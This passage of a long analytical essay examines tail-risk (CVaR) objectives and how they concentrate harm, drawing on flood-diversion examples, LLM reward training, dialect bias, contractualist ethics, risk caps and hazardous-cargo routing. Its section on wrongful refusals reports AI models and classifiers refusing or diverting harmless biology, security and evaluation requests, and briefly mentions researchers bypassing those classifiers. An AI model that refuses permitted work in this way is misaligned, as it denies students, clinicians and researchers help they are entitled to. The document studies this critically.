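| Chittepu and colleagues | The costliest responses across all prompts |
| Liu and colleagues | The lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, averaged over prompts |
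| Zhao and colleagues | Low-scoring responses to each prompt |

Suppose speakers of a minority dialect write 5 per cent of prompts, and the reward model gives very low scores to 20 per cent of the responses they receive and 1 per cent of the responses other people receive. Very low scores then make up about 2 per cent of all responses, and about half of them go to responses to dialect speakers. A method that trains on the worst 2 per cent of responses pooled across prompts therefore devotes about half its training to these users, compared with 5 per cent for a method that takes the worst 2 per cent for each prompt.

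The effect of pooling on a minority depends on whether the reward model scores them accurately. If their low scores are accurate, pooling directs training to the people the model serves worst, much as CVaR over individuals did in the recommender experiment, but false alarms teach the model to avoid the minority's way of speaking. None of the three CVaR papers reports this accuracy in its main results.

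### Wrongful refusals

A model can also avoid harmful output by refusing to answer. The user then gets no help, but a test that measures only harm will give the refusal a good score. Chittepu and colleagues note that stronger training against harm can lead to more refusals.

Refusing harmless requests to prevent a rare catastrophe resembles plan B, because it replaces a rare large loss with frequent small ones. Suppose a catastrophic misuse is a million times as bad as a wrongful refusal. A developer who minimises expected harm refuses a request if it has more than a one in a million chance of causing the catastrophe. A developer who minimises CVaR at α = 0.99 can give harm in the tail 100 times as much weight. If the catastrophe is in the tail, the threshold can fall to one in 100 million, so the developer refuses many more harmless requests.

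Current safeguards against dangerous requests can also burden users whose requests are harmless. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added automated classifiers to detect dangerous requests. The system sends flagged requests to a less capable model. Anthropic said that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests but would trigger in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average.

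That average can conceal large differences between users. If 4 per cent of sessions were about biology and the classifier diverted every one of them, the overall figure would still be below 5 per cent. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic. An August update cut biology-related diversions by about 85 per cent, mostly benefiting people with everyday health questions, students and clinical staff. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research.

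The update probably concentrated the remaining burden without increasing it for anyone. Suppose researchers accounted for 100 of every 1,000 diversions before the update, and all 100 continued while the total fell to 150. Their share would rise from 10 to 67 per cent, although each researcher would be no worse off.

Security work followed a similar pattern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers deliberately block. After Amazon researchers bypassed the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flagged routine coding and debugging more often. The benefit was probably small, because several less capable models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic widened the cybersecurity margin again for the later Fable 5.1, while reporting fewer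 false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch.

Outsiders have run into these limits too. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker model. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher's blog post on bede.im, describes a question about removing human cells from clinical samples before looking for microbes. Claude Opus 5.5 refused it on biosecurity grounds, while its predecessor, Opus 5, and four freely downloadable models answered. This is only one prompt, but it suggests that a refusal may delay a legitimate user without keeping much from anyone willing to switch models.

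The system can also divert a request because of text that the user didn't write. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks cover files and web search results as well as the user's message. The company is working on considering signs that an account is trustworthy. That could help established researchers, but perhaps not a student or an independent scientist with a new account.

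None of this shows that the developer used a tail objective. A developer who minimises expected harm would also block biology questions if the possible catastrophe were bad enough. The safeguards show that caution burdens some professions more than others, and that a better classifier can remove much of that burden.

### Dialect and identity terms

Researchers found uneven effects by dialect and identity before anyone applied CVaR to language models. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues showed that classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Jesse Dodge and colleagues later examined a large collection of web text whose creators had removed every page containing a word on a blocklist. The filter removed 42 per cent of documents in African American English and 6.2 per cent of those in white-aligned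 English.

In 2021 Albert Xu and colleagues tested several ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. These methods harmed the model's performance more on African American English and on text that mentions minority groups than on other text, largely because harmless mentions of minorities often carried toxic labels in the training data. The same year, Johannes Welbl and colleagues found that after strong detoxification, human raters often disagreed with the automatic scores that still marked a response as toxic. This is a particular problem for a tail objective because it trains on those responses.

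Refusals can also depend on who seems to be asking. In 2024, Elinor Poole-Dayan, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara added short user biographies to factual questions. Claude 3 Opus refused nearly 11 per cent of questions when the biography described a less educated non-native English speaker, and 3.6 per cent when there was no biography. Those figures are too old to describe current models. Anthropic's 2026 figures count sessions and subject areas, so they can't show whether a similar gap remains.

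### Separating the objective from the classifier

Unequal refusals could come from the tail objective, a biased classifier, or both. To separate these causes, researchers could train four versions of the same model on the same prompts, two to minimise average harm and two to minimise its CVaR. Within each pair, one would learn from the usual reward model and the other from scores corrected by people who speak the dialects in question.

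Suppose these were the results. Each figure is the wrongful refusal rate for dialect speakers minus the rate for everyone else, in percentage points.

| | Corrected scores | Usual reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm | 0 | 4 |
| CVaR | 1 | 12 |

In this invented case, the tail objective alone adds 1 point and the biased reward model alone adds 4. Together they add 12, so 7 points come from the combination. Correcting the scores would remove most of the gap while keeping the tail objective. If the bottom-left figure were 10, correcting the scores would help much less.

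The versions would need to be equally helpful overall. Otherwise a CVaR model could look biased merely because it refused everyone more often. Researchers would also have to judge refusals with human raters or an independent model, since the reward model used in training would repeat its own mistakes.

Liu and colleagues have done part of this. Their fixed-tail models use the same base model, prompts and reward model, and differ only in the tail share. The team also checked some results with a separate language model as judge. The remaining steps are to label the prompts by dialect or by the groups they mention, add a version that minimises the plain average, and repeat the training with corrected scores.

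The equivalent test for cars should be easier because a simulator records exactly where every cyclist is. Geisslinger and colleagues had to adjust their harm estimates because the crash data were biased against front-seat passengers, and they warn that bias in the risk model carries over into the car's decisions. In a simulator, researchers could run the same planner with perfect positions and with realistic detection errors, minimising average harm and then CVaR under each condition, and report the risk to cyclists separately in each case.

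## Whether concentrating harm is unfair, and what lotteries and compensation change

A simulator can show how much risk a driving policy puts on cyclists, but not whether doing so is wrong. Plans A and B are useful for that question because both harm 10 people on average. Anyone who prefers plan A must therefore object to how plan B divides the harm, while anyone who prefers plan B must have a reason beyond the average to avoid the great flood.

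### Equal chances and equal outcomes

As Rheinberger and Treich summarise it, the economist John Harsanyi proposed in 1955 that a planner should maximise the sum of people's expected utilities, choosing as if behind a veil of ignorance. Behind the veil, the planner does not know which member of society they will be. Someone who might be any of the town's 1,000 residents has a 1 per cent chance of harm under either plan, so plans A and B are equally good by this test.

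Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's argument in 1967. Suppose one of two people must die, and the planner thinks either death equally bad. In expected utility theory, replacing one outcome of a gamble with an equally good one never changes the gamble's value, so tossing a coin to pick the victim is exactly as good as naming one. Diamond thought the toss was fairer because it gives both people a chance of surviving. A defender of Harsanyi can answer that dying after losing a fair toss is a different outcome from dying without ever having had a chance. But a planner who treats these as different outcomes is already counting fairness as well as deaths.

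Diamond was concerned with equality before the event (ex ante equality), which depends on how similar people's risks are. Equality after the event (ex post equality) depends on how similar their fates turn out to be. Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, put both into one model for ranking policies, along with the number of deaths. Sarin (1983), in *Measuring Equity in Public Risk*, gave a simple version:

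score = K_y · E[−(y/N)²] + K_θ · θ + K_φ · φ

Here y is the number of deaths among N people, and the K's are weights the planner chooses. Ex ante equality, φ, is minus the sum of the gaps between each person's risk and the average risk. For two people, ex post equality, θ, is the probability that both live or both die. The table shows the formula's results for the four two-person arrangements from Keeney's setting, each with one expected death.

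| | Equality before (φ) | Equality after (θ) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 always dies | −1 | 0 | −0.25K_y − K_φ |
| A coin toss picks one victim | 0 | 0 | −0.25K_y |
| Two independent risks of ½ | 0 | 0.5 | −0.375K_y + 0.5K_θ |
| Both die or both live | 0 | 1 | −0.5K_y + K_θ |

A planner who gives any weight to ex ante equality prefers the coin toss to a fixed victim. The planner also prefers the coin toss to both people sharing the same fate if K_θ is less than a quarter of K_y, but prefers the shared fate if K_θ is more than that.

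For larger groups, Sarin measures ex post equality by the average of ((2y − N)/N)², where y is the number of deaths in a group of N people. This is 1 when everyone shares the same fate and 0 when exactly half die. If each harm in the town counts as a death, the measure is 1 for plan A and 0.962 for both plan B and plan C, the lottery among twenty districts. Ex ante equality is 0 for A and C but −19 for B, so plan C beats plan B.

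The choice between A and C again depends on whether K_θ is more than a quarter of K_y. Expanding the square gives 4(y/N)² − 4(y/N) + 1, so when the average number of deaths is fixed, a wider spread of deaths raises ex post equality and lowers the first term of the score. In this model, the preference for people to share the same fate therefore directly conflicts with the preference for avoiding catastrophes.

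A planner who cares about ex post equality might score each outcome with a function that gives extra weight to the badly off, then average the scores. In *Assessing risky social situations*, Marc Fleurbaey objects that the standard way of doing this overrides people's preferences even when no inequality can arise. Suppose the planner can either give everyone a welfare of 4 for certain or toss a single coin that gives everyone either 0 or 9. Everybody prefers the toss, which averages 4.5. But a planner who adds up the square roots of welfare gets 2 per person from the certain option and an average of 1.5 from the toss, and so chooses the certain option.

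Fleurbaey's own criterion replaces each outcome with the level of welfare that would be just as good if everyone had it, then averages those levels. The toss scores 4.5 and wins. In the town, if an unharmed person has a welfare of 1 and a harmed person 0, and the square roots are kept, Plan A scores 0.99, while B and C both score 0.9805. Leaving the river alone, Plan A, therefore ranks first, and the lottery's score is no higher for equalising risks.

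### How harm falls across groups

Suppose the town could draw lots to choose 50 scattered individuals instead of a whole district. Everyone's risk would still be 0.01 and each event would still harm 50 people, so Sarin's score would not change. Yet losing two or three homes in every district is quite different from losing every home in one. Fishburn and Straffin (1989), in *Equity Considerations in Public Risks Evaluation*, noticed that earlier work had left out this difference. Fishburn and Sarin (1991) developed the idea formally in *Dispersive Equity and Social Risk*.

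Dispersive equity concerns how deaths are distributed across the groups in a population, regardless of how many people die. Fishburn and Sarin distinguish it from equality of individual risks, equality of group risks and equality of final outcomes. Plan B scores badly on dispersive equity because every victim comes from the same village. Plan C spreads the harm across districts over time, but in any one flood a single district suffers all of it. A power company that has to disconnect 5 per cent of its customers may be able to choose scattered houses, which isn't possible with floodwater.

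Scattering harm is not always kinder than concentrating it. Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli (2008), in *Shared Destinies and the Measurement of Social Risk Equity*, argue that people care how many others share their fate. They imagine a sinking boat with five passengers and two ways to use its lifeboat. Each passenger's risk is the same either way, and so is the probability of each death toll. But one option gives a single passenger a 1 in 4 chance of dying alone, while the other gives two different passengers a 1 in 8 chance each. Whether scattered or concentrated flooding is worse probably depends on how neighbours can help each other. People may organise together if their whole street has flooded, but they have somewhere to sleep if their neighbours' homes are dry.

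### The villager's complaint

The indices above rank plans for society as a whole, so they don't say what a particular villager could object to. A theory called contractualism, which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed, starts from such objections. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, extended it to risk, and Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out the result and criticises it. Applied to the town, the argument goes like this:

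1. A plan is permissible only if the planner can justify it to each person.
2. People can object only on their own behalf, so the planner may not add up many small complaints to outweigh a large one.
3. Under uncertainty, the strength of a complaint is the size of the possible harm multiplied by that person's probability of suffering it, judged before the decision.
4. Plan B raises a villager's risk by 0.19 compared with plan A. Plan A raises a city resident's risk by 0.01 compared with plan B.
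5. The planner should choose the plan against which the strongest complaint is weakest, which is plan A.

The villager's complaint is 19 times as strong as any city resident's, and there being 950 city residents makes no difference.

Frick uses an example about vaccines to defend discounting complaints by their probability. A virus will kill a million children unless they get one of three vaccines. The first saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. The second gives each child an independent 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death. The third leaves 999,000 children in full health but is certain to fail for 1,000 whom doctors can already identify.

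If full health is worth 10 and life with a paralysed leg 8, the second vaccine is worth 9.99 to each child. Anyone choosing for any one child would therefore prefer it to the first vaccine. Nobody could justify the third vaccine that way to its 1,000 identified victims. Frick therefore ranks the second vaccine above the first, and the first above the third. Plan B resembles the third vaccine. Plan C is closer to the second, although its victims all live in the same district.

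Other contractualists judge complaints after the event. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, suggests that when the number of victims is uncertain, they could take the worst-off person in each outcome, whoever it turns out to be, and discount that person's complaint by the probability that the harm doesn't happen. In the town, the worst-off person suffers harm with probability 0.01 under A and 0.2 under both B and C. So both groups of contractualists prefer A to B, but only those who judge complaints before the event think the lottery, C, improves on B.

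### Large numbers and unknown victims

Refusing to add up complaints becomes hard to accept when one plan harms far more people than the other. If the city had 95,000 residents instead of 950, plan A would harm about 950 people on average, while plan B would still harm only 10. The strongest complaints would be the same as before, so the argument would still favour plan A.

Frick faces this problem in a case about miners. Jones is trapped underground, and the money for a rescue could instead cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3 to 1 per cent for each of 100 other miners, saving two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones, because no other miner has a claim as strong. But with 1,000 other miners, the same cut in risk would save 20 lives on average, and Frick concedes that at some point the total has to count. Rüger finds this ad hoc and suspects that contractualism matters little once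 other principles can overrule it. The concession doesn't affect the comparison of plans A and B, because their totals are equal.

Rüger's main objection concerns victims whom nobody can identify. A villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose whether he shoots at one box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, disfiguring their occupants and leaving each with a welfare of 9.5 out of 10. If you can see that Zeta is in the fatal box, contractualists agree that you should spare her. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage has an expected welfare of 9.62 if the villain shoots at the fatal box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Under Frick's rule, you may then let the person in the fatal box die. Rüger doesn't see how making the glass opaque could matter so much.

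A planner might use ignorance as an excuse. If nobody has surveyed the land, the planner can't tell which district will flood, and every resident's complaint looks small. Frick defends acting without that knowledge by arguing that the cost of finding out can justifiably be limited, so his defence probably wouldn't excuse a planner who skipped a cheap survey.

Steuwer offers a different solution, using two cases from Michael Otsuka. In one, a dust cloud will kill the one Californian with a certain genetic trait, but nobody knows who has it. In the other, a giant roulette wheel picks one Californian at random to die. On the available evidence, each of 40 million people has the same tiny risk in both cases. Steuwer argues that the person with the trait has a full complaint against certain death because their fate is already settled, but that nobody has such a complaint against the wheel. Otsuka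 disagrees about the wheel, and in both cases would rather a man in Florida lose his leg than a Californian die.

### The merits of catastrophe aversion

A planner who prefers B to A must think that flooding 1,000 people once is worse than flooding 50 people twenty times. One reason, apart from the strain on hospitals and shelters, which the planner can enter in the harm table directly, is that the loss may be irreversible. When one district floods, 950 people are left to help it recover, but a town that loses everyone may never recover. Rheinberger and Treich quote Cass Sunstein's extreme example of a one in a million chance of killing 200 million Americans, compared with the certain death of 200. The expected loss is 200 lives in both cases, but Sunstein would give priority to the first because losing about two-thirds of the population would be far more than a million times as bad for society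 as losing 200 people.

The loss of a whole community is also a reason to avoid the great flood, but it doesn't clearly favour plan B, because the village is a community too. Few villages would survive a flood every five years, and Pinhook did not survive the flood of 2011.

The main argument against catastrophe aversion is that each death is equally bad for the person who dies, however many others die that day. Giving extra weight to deaths in large disasters means giving relatively less to deaths in small accidents. Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who have to fly and can split up among four aircraft, one of which is defective, or travel together. Each person's chance of survival is the same either way, but if they all take the same plane, there is almost no chance that some of them will be left to mourn the others. The family therefore has good reason to fly together, even though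 this makes a larger disaster possible.

Gajdos and colleagues give a case in which either attitude seems defensible. Four passengers have a lifeboat built for two. If they draw lots for the seats, two will certainly die. If they all climb in, there is an even chance that the boat sinks and kills everyone. Each passenger has a 50% risk of death either way. A skipper who wants to avoid catastrophe would draw lots, while one who wants the passengers to share a common fate would let them all aboard.

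The better reasons for catastrophe aversion all depend on effects other than the deaths themselves, such as the collapse of services or the loss of everyone who could rebuild. These effects vary between disasters, so they may justify a large extra weight for a disaster that destroys a country and almost none for one that destroys twenty unconnected houses.

### What people prefer in surveys

In a 1982 survey by Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott, 100 of 118 people preferred one certain death in a group of 100 to an independent 1 per cent risk for each member, which carried about a 26 per cent chance of two or more deaths. But when Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin repeated the question a few years later, 42 of 53 respondents preferred the independent risks.

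Keller and Sarin also asked about 100 islanders exposed to a fatal disease. A health officer could give everyone the same dose of serum, leaving each islander with a 10 per cent risk of death, or give it all to the 50 northerners, cutting their risk to 5 per cent but leaving the southerners' at 15 per cent. All but one of the 53 respondents chose equal doses. Rheinberger and Treich count this as evidence against catastrophe aversion, because equal doses make the number of deaths more variable. But the variance rises only from 8.75 to 9, which hardly anyone would notice. The answers are much better evidence that people want equal risks, and respondents' choices almost perfectly matched their views of which option was fairer.

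Questions about accidents separate the two motives better. In a 1995 survey about the London Underground, only 20 per cent of 222 people agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, and only 23 per cent wanted to spend a safety budget on preventing large accidents rather than small ones. Earlier, more than 70 per cent of several hundred students had preferred reducing the frequency of accidents that kill one person to reducing that of accidents that kill 300. In a Swedish study of road safety, the public also preferred to prevent frequent small accidents, while officials were evenly split.

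The type of hazard seems to matter. A study of power generation found strong aversion to nuclear catastrophes. For road accidents, Rheinberger estimated that badness rises with the number of deaths raised to the power 0.84, so ten deaths are only about seven times as bad as one. Professional responsibility may matter too, since senior French officials showed strong catastrophe aversion, but the sample was very small, with only 22 officials.

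Wording can reverse which option most people choose. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would certainly save 200 of them, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the question described the outcomes as lives saved, 72 per cent chose the certain option, but when it described the same outcomes as deaths, 78 per cent chose the gamble. James Druckman later gave people both descriptions at once, and 43 per cent chose the certain option.

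Rheinberger and Treich conclude that most respondents don't want regulators to be catastrophe averse about risks to life, although the surveys are hypothetical and ask people to play an unfamiliar role. The evidence that people value equality is firmer. In *Preferences for Equality in Environmental Outcomes*, a survey on environmental health, the average respondent would accept a 22 per cent higher average risk if everyone shared it equally. The same respondents would give up only 5 per cent of average income to make everyone's income equal. On this evidence, a planner who chose plan B over plan A could not claim to be doing what the public wants.

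### Drawing lots for each flood

Plan C draws lots among the twenty districts, which keeps plan B's benefit under a tail objective without singling out the village. CVaR at 0.99 is still 50, as in plan B, but everyone's annual risk is 0.01. No resident has a complaint based on prospects, because nobody's risk is higher than if the river were left alone.

For this to work, the authorities have to draw again before each flood. Suppose instead that they draw once and build gates only at the losing district. Everyone's risk is still 0.01 before the draw, but afterwards the town has plan B with a different village. The difference becomes clear over 30 years:

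| | New draw for each flood | One draw at the start | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual risk before any draw | 0.01 for everyone | 0.01 for everyone | 0.2 in the village, 0 in the city |
| Annual risk after the first draw | 0.01 for everyone | 0.2 in one district, 0 elsewhere | 0.2 in the village, 0 in the city |
| People flooded at least once in 30 years, on average | 260 | 50 | 50 |
| Floods for each of those people, on average | 1.15 | 6 | 6 |
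| CVaR of yearly harm at 0.99 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If the authorities hold only one draw, they can truthfully say in the first year that everyone had the same chance. By the twentieth year, that is little comfort to people who have been flooded four times, and none to children born in the district since the draw, because they were never part of it.

Geography can also limit a lottery or rule it out. If only five of the twenty districts lie low enough to take the water, each of their 250 residents has an annual risk of 0.2/5 = 0.04, four times the risk under plan A. If only the village lies low enough, a lottery is impossible. Opening every gate is no substitute for a lottery if the terrain will always send the water into the same district. The residents of that district are then in the position of the Californian with the genetic trait, and on Steuwer's view they have a full complaint even before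 anyone knows which district it is.

Repeated lotteries will also flood some people more often than others by chance. Over 30 years, about 36 of the 1,000 residents would flood at least twice on average, while 740 would never flood. *Ex Ante Equity in Public Risk* (1989) proposes considering past inequity when judging whether current risks are fair, which suggests excusing districts that have already been flooded. Strict rotation would do this, but with a diversion every five years on average, a full round of twenty districts would take about a century. At any point in the round, the next district in line would have an annual risk of 0.2 and the other districts would have none.

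Drawing lots among the districts that have not yet flooded is a compromise. Every district starts with a risk of 0.01, but the risk to each remaining district rises to 0.02 after ten have flooded, and the last district faces a risk of 0.2. A planner has to choose between keeping risks equal each year and making burdens equal over a century.

### Paying the people who flood

Where geography rules out a lottery, the city could pay the village. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) quotes Robert Nozick's standard of full compensation, under which a person ends up no worse off than if the action had never taken place. Suppose a flood costs each person it reaches $100,000. Plan B raises a villager's expected loss from $1,000 to $20,000 a year, so full compensation for 50 villagers costs $950,000 a year on average. Divided among 950 city residents, that is $1,000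 each, which equals the expected loss that plan B saves them.

The two figures match because expected harm is the same under both plans. City residents who pay in full therefore gain nothing on average, but a certain yearly payment of $1,000 replaces their 1 per cent chance of losing $100,000. If they value that certainty, plan B with compensation is insurance that benefits them and leaves the village no worse off. If they would support plan B only without paying, they liked it because somebody else bore the cost.

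Compensation also gives the town a reason to prefer smaller disasters. After a diversion, the 950 dry residents can raise $5 million for the 50 who flooded by paying about $5,300 each. After the great flood, the bill is $100 million and every resident has flooded, so any help has to come from outside.

Endörfer asks whether compensation should be paid before or after harm occurs. In his example, ten million people live under flight paths but never fly, and each has a one in a million lifetime chance of severe injury from falling debris. The airlines' passengers could pay $500,000 to each injured person, or 50 cents in advance to everyone at risk. Both schemes have the same expected value, so anyone who judges complaints purely by prospects has no reason to prefer paying the injured, and should prefer the advance payment if it rises to a dollar. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell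 a farmer who has lost an arm that a dollar was adequate compensation.

People who dislike risk would normally want the insurance-like payment, but Endörfer replies that they would prefer a large enough sum in advance, perhaps $10,000, which would still cover far less than the injured farmer's loss. Adding a general duty to help people in need doesn't solve the view's problem either. If the duty covers the farmer's full loss, contractualists who judge complaints after the event can also permit air travel, so the view loses its main advantage over theirs, which is that it forbids less. If the duty covers only a trip to hospital, the farmer is still badly off.

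The objection is weaker when harm is as frequent as it is in the village. An advance payment of $19,000 a year comes to $570,000 over 30 years, and nearly every villager will be flooded in that time, six times on average. But each villager has about a 13 per cent chance of nine or more floods, and one who is flooded in the first year has only $19,000 to meet a $100,000 loss. Paying after each flood avoids both problems if the money arrives promptly. The easements at Birds Point were paid for in advance, and Pinhook's residents waited years for anything more.

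### Consent

The villagers might also agree to plan B, which would directly answer the complaint-based argument if each of them agreed. A town vote of 950 to 50 only shows that more people benefit from the plan than are harmed by it.

Staying in the village is not clear evidence that a family consented to the risk, because they may have been unable to afford anywhere else. Eyal goes further in *Egalitarian Justice and Innocent Choice*, arguing that a disadvantage can be unjust even if the person freely chose to risk it. In *When do Risky Choices Justify Inequality?*, Hyams proposes judging such cases by a hypothetical choice. For the village, a natural version would ask whether the family would still have chosen the house if they could have afforded a similar one on dry ground.

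The city could make that hypothetical choice real by offering every villager the price of an equivalent home on higher ground, and full compensation after each flood to those who stay. Anyone who then stayed would have a much weaker complaint. If the offer costs more than city residents will pay to remove a 1 per cent risk, they have grounds to leave the river as it is.

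## Limits on the risk any person or group may bear

Compensation can make plan B fairer after the planner has chosen it. A designer can also write a limit into the objective so that the planner rejects plans like B. The limit can apply to each person's risk, the gap in risk between districts, each group's risk, or how losses are distributed across a whole system. Safety regulators and planners of dangerous cargo shipments have used some of these limits for decades, so there is at least some evidence of their drawbacks.

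### A cap on each person's risk

A risk cap is an upper limit, r_max, on the individual risk that anyone may bear. The planner then solves:

minimise CVaR_α(H), subject to r_i ≤ r_max for every person i

A cap of 0.05 rules out plan B, where a villager's risk is 0.2, and permits plan A, where everyone's risk is 0.01. The planner can still divert the river if several low-lying villages of 50 people take turns. The gates open in one year out of five, so if n villages draw lots each time, each has a risk of 0.2/n, and the cap requires at least four of them. (A fixed rota would break a yearly cap whenever a village's turn came next.)

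| Cap on yearly risk | Groups of 50 needed | People who share the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 200 |
| 0.02 | 10 | 500 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 1,000 |

CVaR at 0.99 is 50 and expected harm is 10 in every row, so the cap's only drawback is the extra gates. The last row is plan C, the lottery among all twenty districts. But if only one village lies low enough to take the water, a cap of 0.05 forces the planner to return to plan A, and CVaR rises from 50 to 1,000. The drawbacks of a cap depend largely on how many other people could share the harm.

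Below the cap, the planner can still concentrate harm. If four villages each have an annual risk of 0.05, the other 800 people may have none, and each villager has a 79 per cent chance of at least one flood in 30 years. Caps also protect people poorly if each one covers a single project. Suppose a family lives beside floodgates, a chemical works and a landfill, each with an independent annual risk of 0.04. Every project complies with a cap of 0.05, yet the family has an 11.5 per cent chance of harm each year. A cap on the combined risk would prevent this, but different companies or agencies often run the projects.

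A designer can also set the cap so low that no plan meets it. For example, a cap of 0.005 rules out plans A, B and C, and somebody then has to decide who gets an exemption. The driving software of Geisslinger and colleagues avoids this problem by letting the car exceed its maximum acceptable risk when no other path is available.

### A limit on the gap between zones

Another approach is to compare places with each other. With R_a for the risk in zone a, the planner must satisfy:

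R_a − R_b ≤ μ for every pair of zones a and b

This stops the planner from sending most of the harm to one zone, even if nobody there comes near the cap. But the planner can also comply by making the safer zones more dangerous, which is the levelling-down problem again.

A CVaR objective can fail to penalize that way of complying. Suppose plan B is in force and the planner has to reduce the largest gap between districts from 0.2 to 0.16. It could neglect the drains in the city's 19 districts until each floods one year in 25, never in the same year as any other district. No year is worse than a diversion year, so CVaR stays at 50, but expected harm rises from 10 to 48. Giving some weight to the mean would discourage this, as it did with the neglected levees.

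### A separate constraint for each group

The planner can also apply a chance constraint to each group separately. With s for a share of the group's members and ε_g for the probability permitted to group g, it reads:

P(more than a share s of group g suffers harm) ≤ ε_g for every group g

If s is one half and every ε_g is 0.05, plan A passes but plan B fails, because under plan B the whole village floods with probability 0.2. Unlike a constraint on total harm, this constraint protects a group no matter how small it is.

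The result depends on where the designer draws the boundaries. If the designer puts the village in a parish with 150 people who live on a hill, each diversion harms only a quarter of the parish, and plan B passes. The planner can also concentrate harm inside a group. Flooding the same 25 villagers every year would satisfy the constraint, because the limit applies only to harming more than half of a group, and 25 is exactly half of the village.

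A limit on each group's CVaR could replace the chance constraint, but it protects people from frequent harm only if α is low enough for the limit to cover far more than the extreme tail. At α = 0.99, the village's CVaR is 50 under both plans, because every villager is flooded in the worst 1 per cent of cases either way. At α = 0.8, it is 2.5 under plan A and 50 under plan B.

### Fair shares of a system-wide risk

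Some financial mathematicians want a single measure that covers a whole system of banks and also settles what each bank should pay. Francesca Biagini and colleagues published one in 2020. Write L_i for member i's loss, u_i for a utility function that penalises large losses heavily, and Y_i for the money that member i receives from a common fund, which can differ between scenarios. The system's risk is the smallest fund d that keeps total expected utility at or above a required level B:

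ρ = min { d : Y_1 + … + Y_N = d in every scenario, and Σ E[u_i(Y_i − L_i)] ≥ B }

Each member contributes the average of its payment Y_i across scenarios, with extra weight on those where the total loss is large. Biagini and colleagues call this fair because, if payments are priced using these weights, each member would choose the same payments for itself.

Suppose that each flooded home in the town causes a loss of $100,000, that everyone has the utility function u(x) = −e^(−x) with x in units of $100,000, and that a town without losses needs no fund. The measure then equals 1,000 · ln E[e^(H/1000)].

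| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fund | $1.70 million | $1.02 million |
| Contribution of a villager | $1,700 | $20,800 |
| Contribution of a city resident | $1,700 | about zero |

The fund spreads the loss evenly after each flood, so no family faces ruin. But a planner who minimises the fund chooses plan B and charges the villagers for it. The contributions are fair in the way insurance premiums are, because people at higher risk pay more. That makes sense for a bank that chose its own investments, but the villagers are expensive to insure because of the planner's decision. The method could count as protection for the village only if the city paid the extra premium, and it offers little help when the harm is death.

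### Routing dangerous cargo

Planners of dangerous cargo have tried to combine tail objectives with limits on unequal risk. Toumazis, Kwon and Batta, in *Value-at-Risk and Conditional Value-at-Risk Minimization for Hazardous Materials Routing*, explain how VaR works for a single trip. Each stretch of road has an accident probability p and a consequence c, which is usually the number of people close enough to suffer harm. The VaR of the route is the smallest level β at which:

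(sum of p over all stretches where c is greater than β) ≤ 1 − α

A planner who minimises VaR can ignore the worst stretches of a route, as long as their accident probabilities add up to no more than 1 − α. With one accident per million miles and α = 0.999995, the planner can ignore the worst five miles of the trip. A truck could spend those five miles in the most crowded part of a city without changing the VaR. Toumazis and colleagues use CVaR partly because VaR ignores the tail in this way.

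Both measures also allow the planner to send every truck down the same road. Kang, Batta and Kwon (2013), in *Generalized Route Planning Model for Hazardous Material Transportation with VaR and Equity*, point out that, without an equity limit, planning many trips splits into a separate problem for each combination of material, origin and destination. Trucks carrying the same material between the same two places then tend to take the same route, so the people beside it bear the risk of every trip while people elsewhere bear none. A planner who minimises average harm has the same problem, so the concentration comes as much from planning trips separately as from the tail objective.

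Kang and colleagues tested a limit on the difference in risk between zones around Albany, New York. Their network had 90 junctions and 108 road links, and they planned 56 shipments of two chemicals, benzyl chloride and toluene, between ten pairs of places. For each pair, they found the 30 routes with the lowest VaR and kept five or ten that overlapped as little as possible. They then minimised the sum of the trips' VaRs while keeping the difference in cumulative VaR between any two zones to at most μ. The next table gives their results for 28 zones and ten candidate routes.

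| Permitted gap μ | Total VaR |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,324,372 |
| 2,000 | 1,335,767 |
| 4,000 or 6,000 | 1,340,338 |
| 8,000 | 1,324,372 |
| 10,000 | 1,309,568 |

Making the limit ten times as strict raised total VaR by only 1.1 per cent. Kang and colleagues conclude that a modest increase in VaR can be enough to meet quite stringent equity requirements, and cite 1990 work by Gopalan and colleagues that reached a similar conclusion for average risk.

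The Albany figures are weaker support than they seem. Any set of routes that satisfies a limit of 1,000 also satisfies a limit of 4,000, so the lowest possible VaR can't be higher under the looser limit. The table shows a higher VaR there, so at least some of these figures are not true minimums. The routes also don't seem to have satisfied the limit. In the version with five candidate routes and a limit of 1,000, one zone has a cumulative VaR of about 220,000 for toluene alone, while 22 of the 28 zones have none. Loosening the limit to 10,000 changed the figures for only one zone. Equity may well require little increase in VaR around Albany, but this experiment can't show that because the limit hardly changed the trucks' routes.

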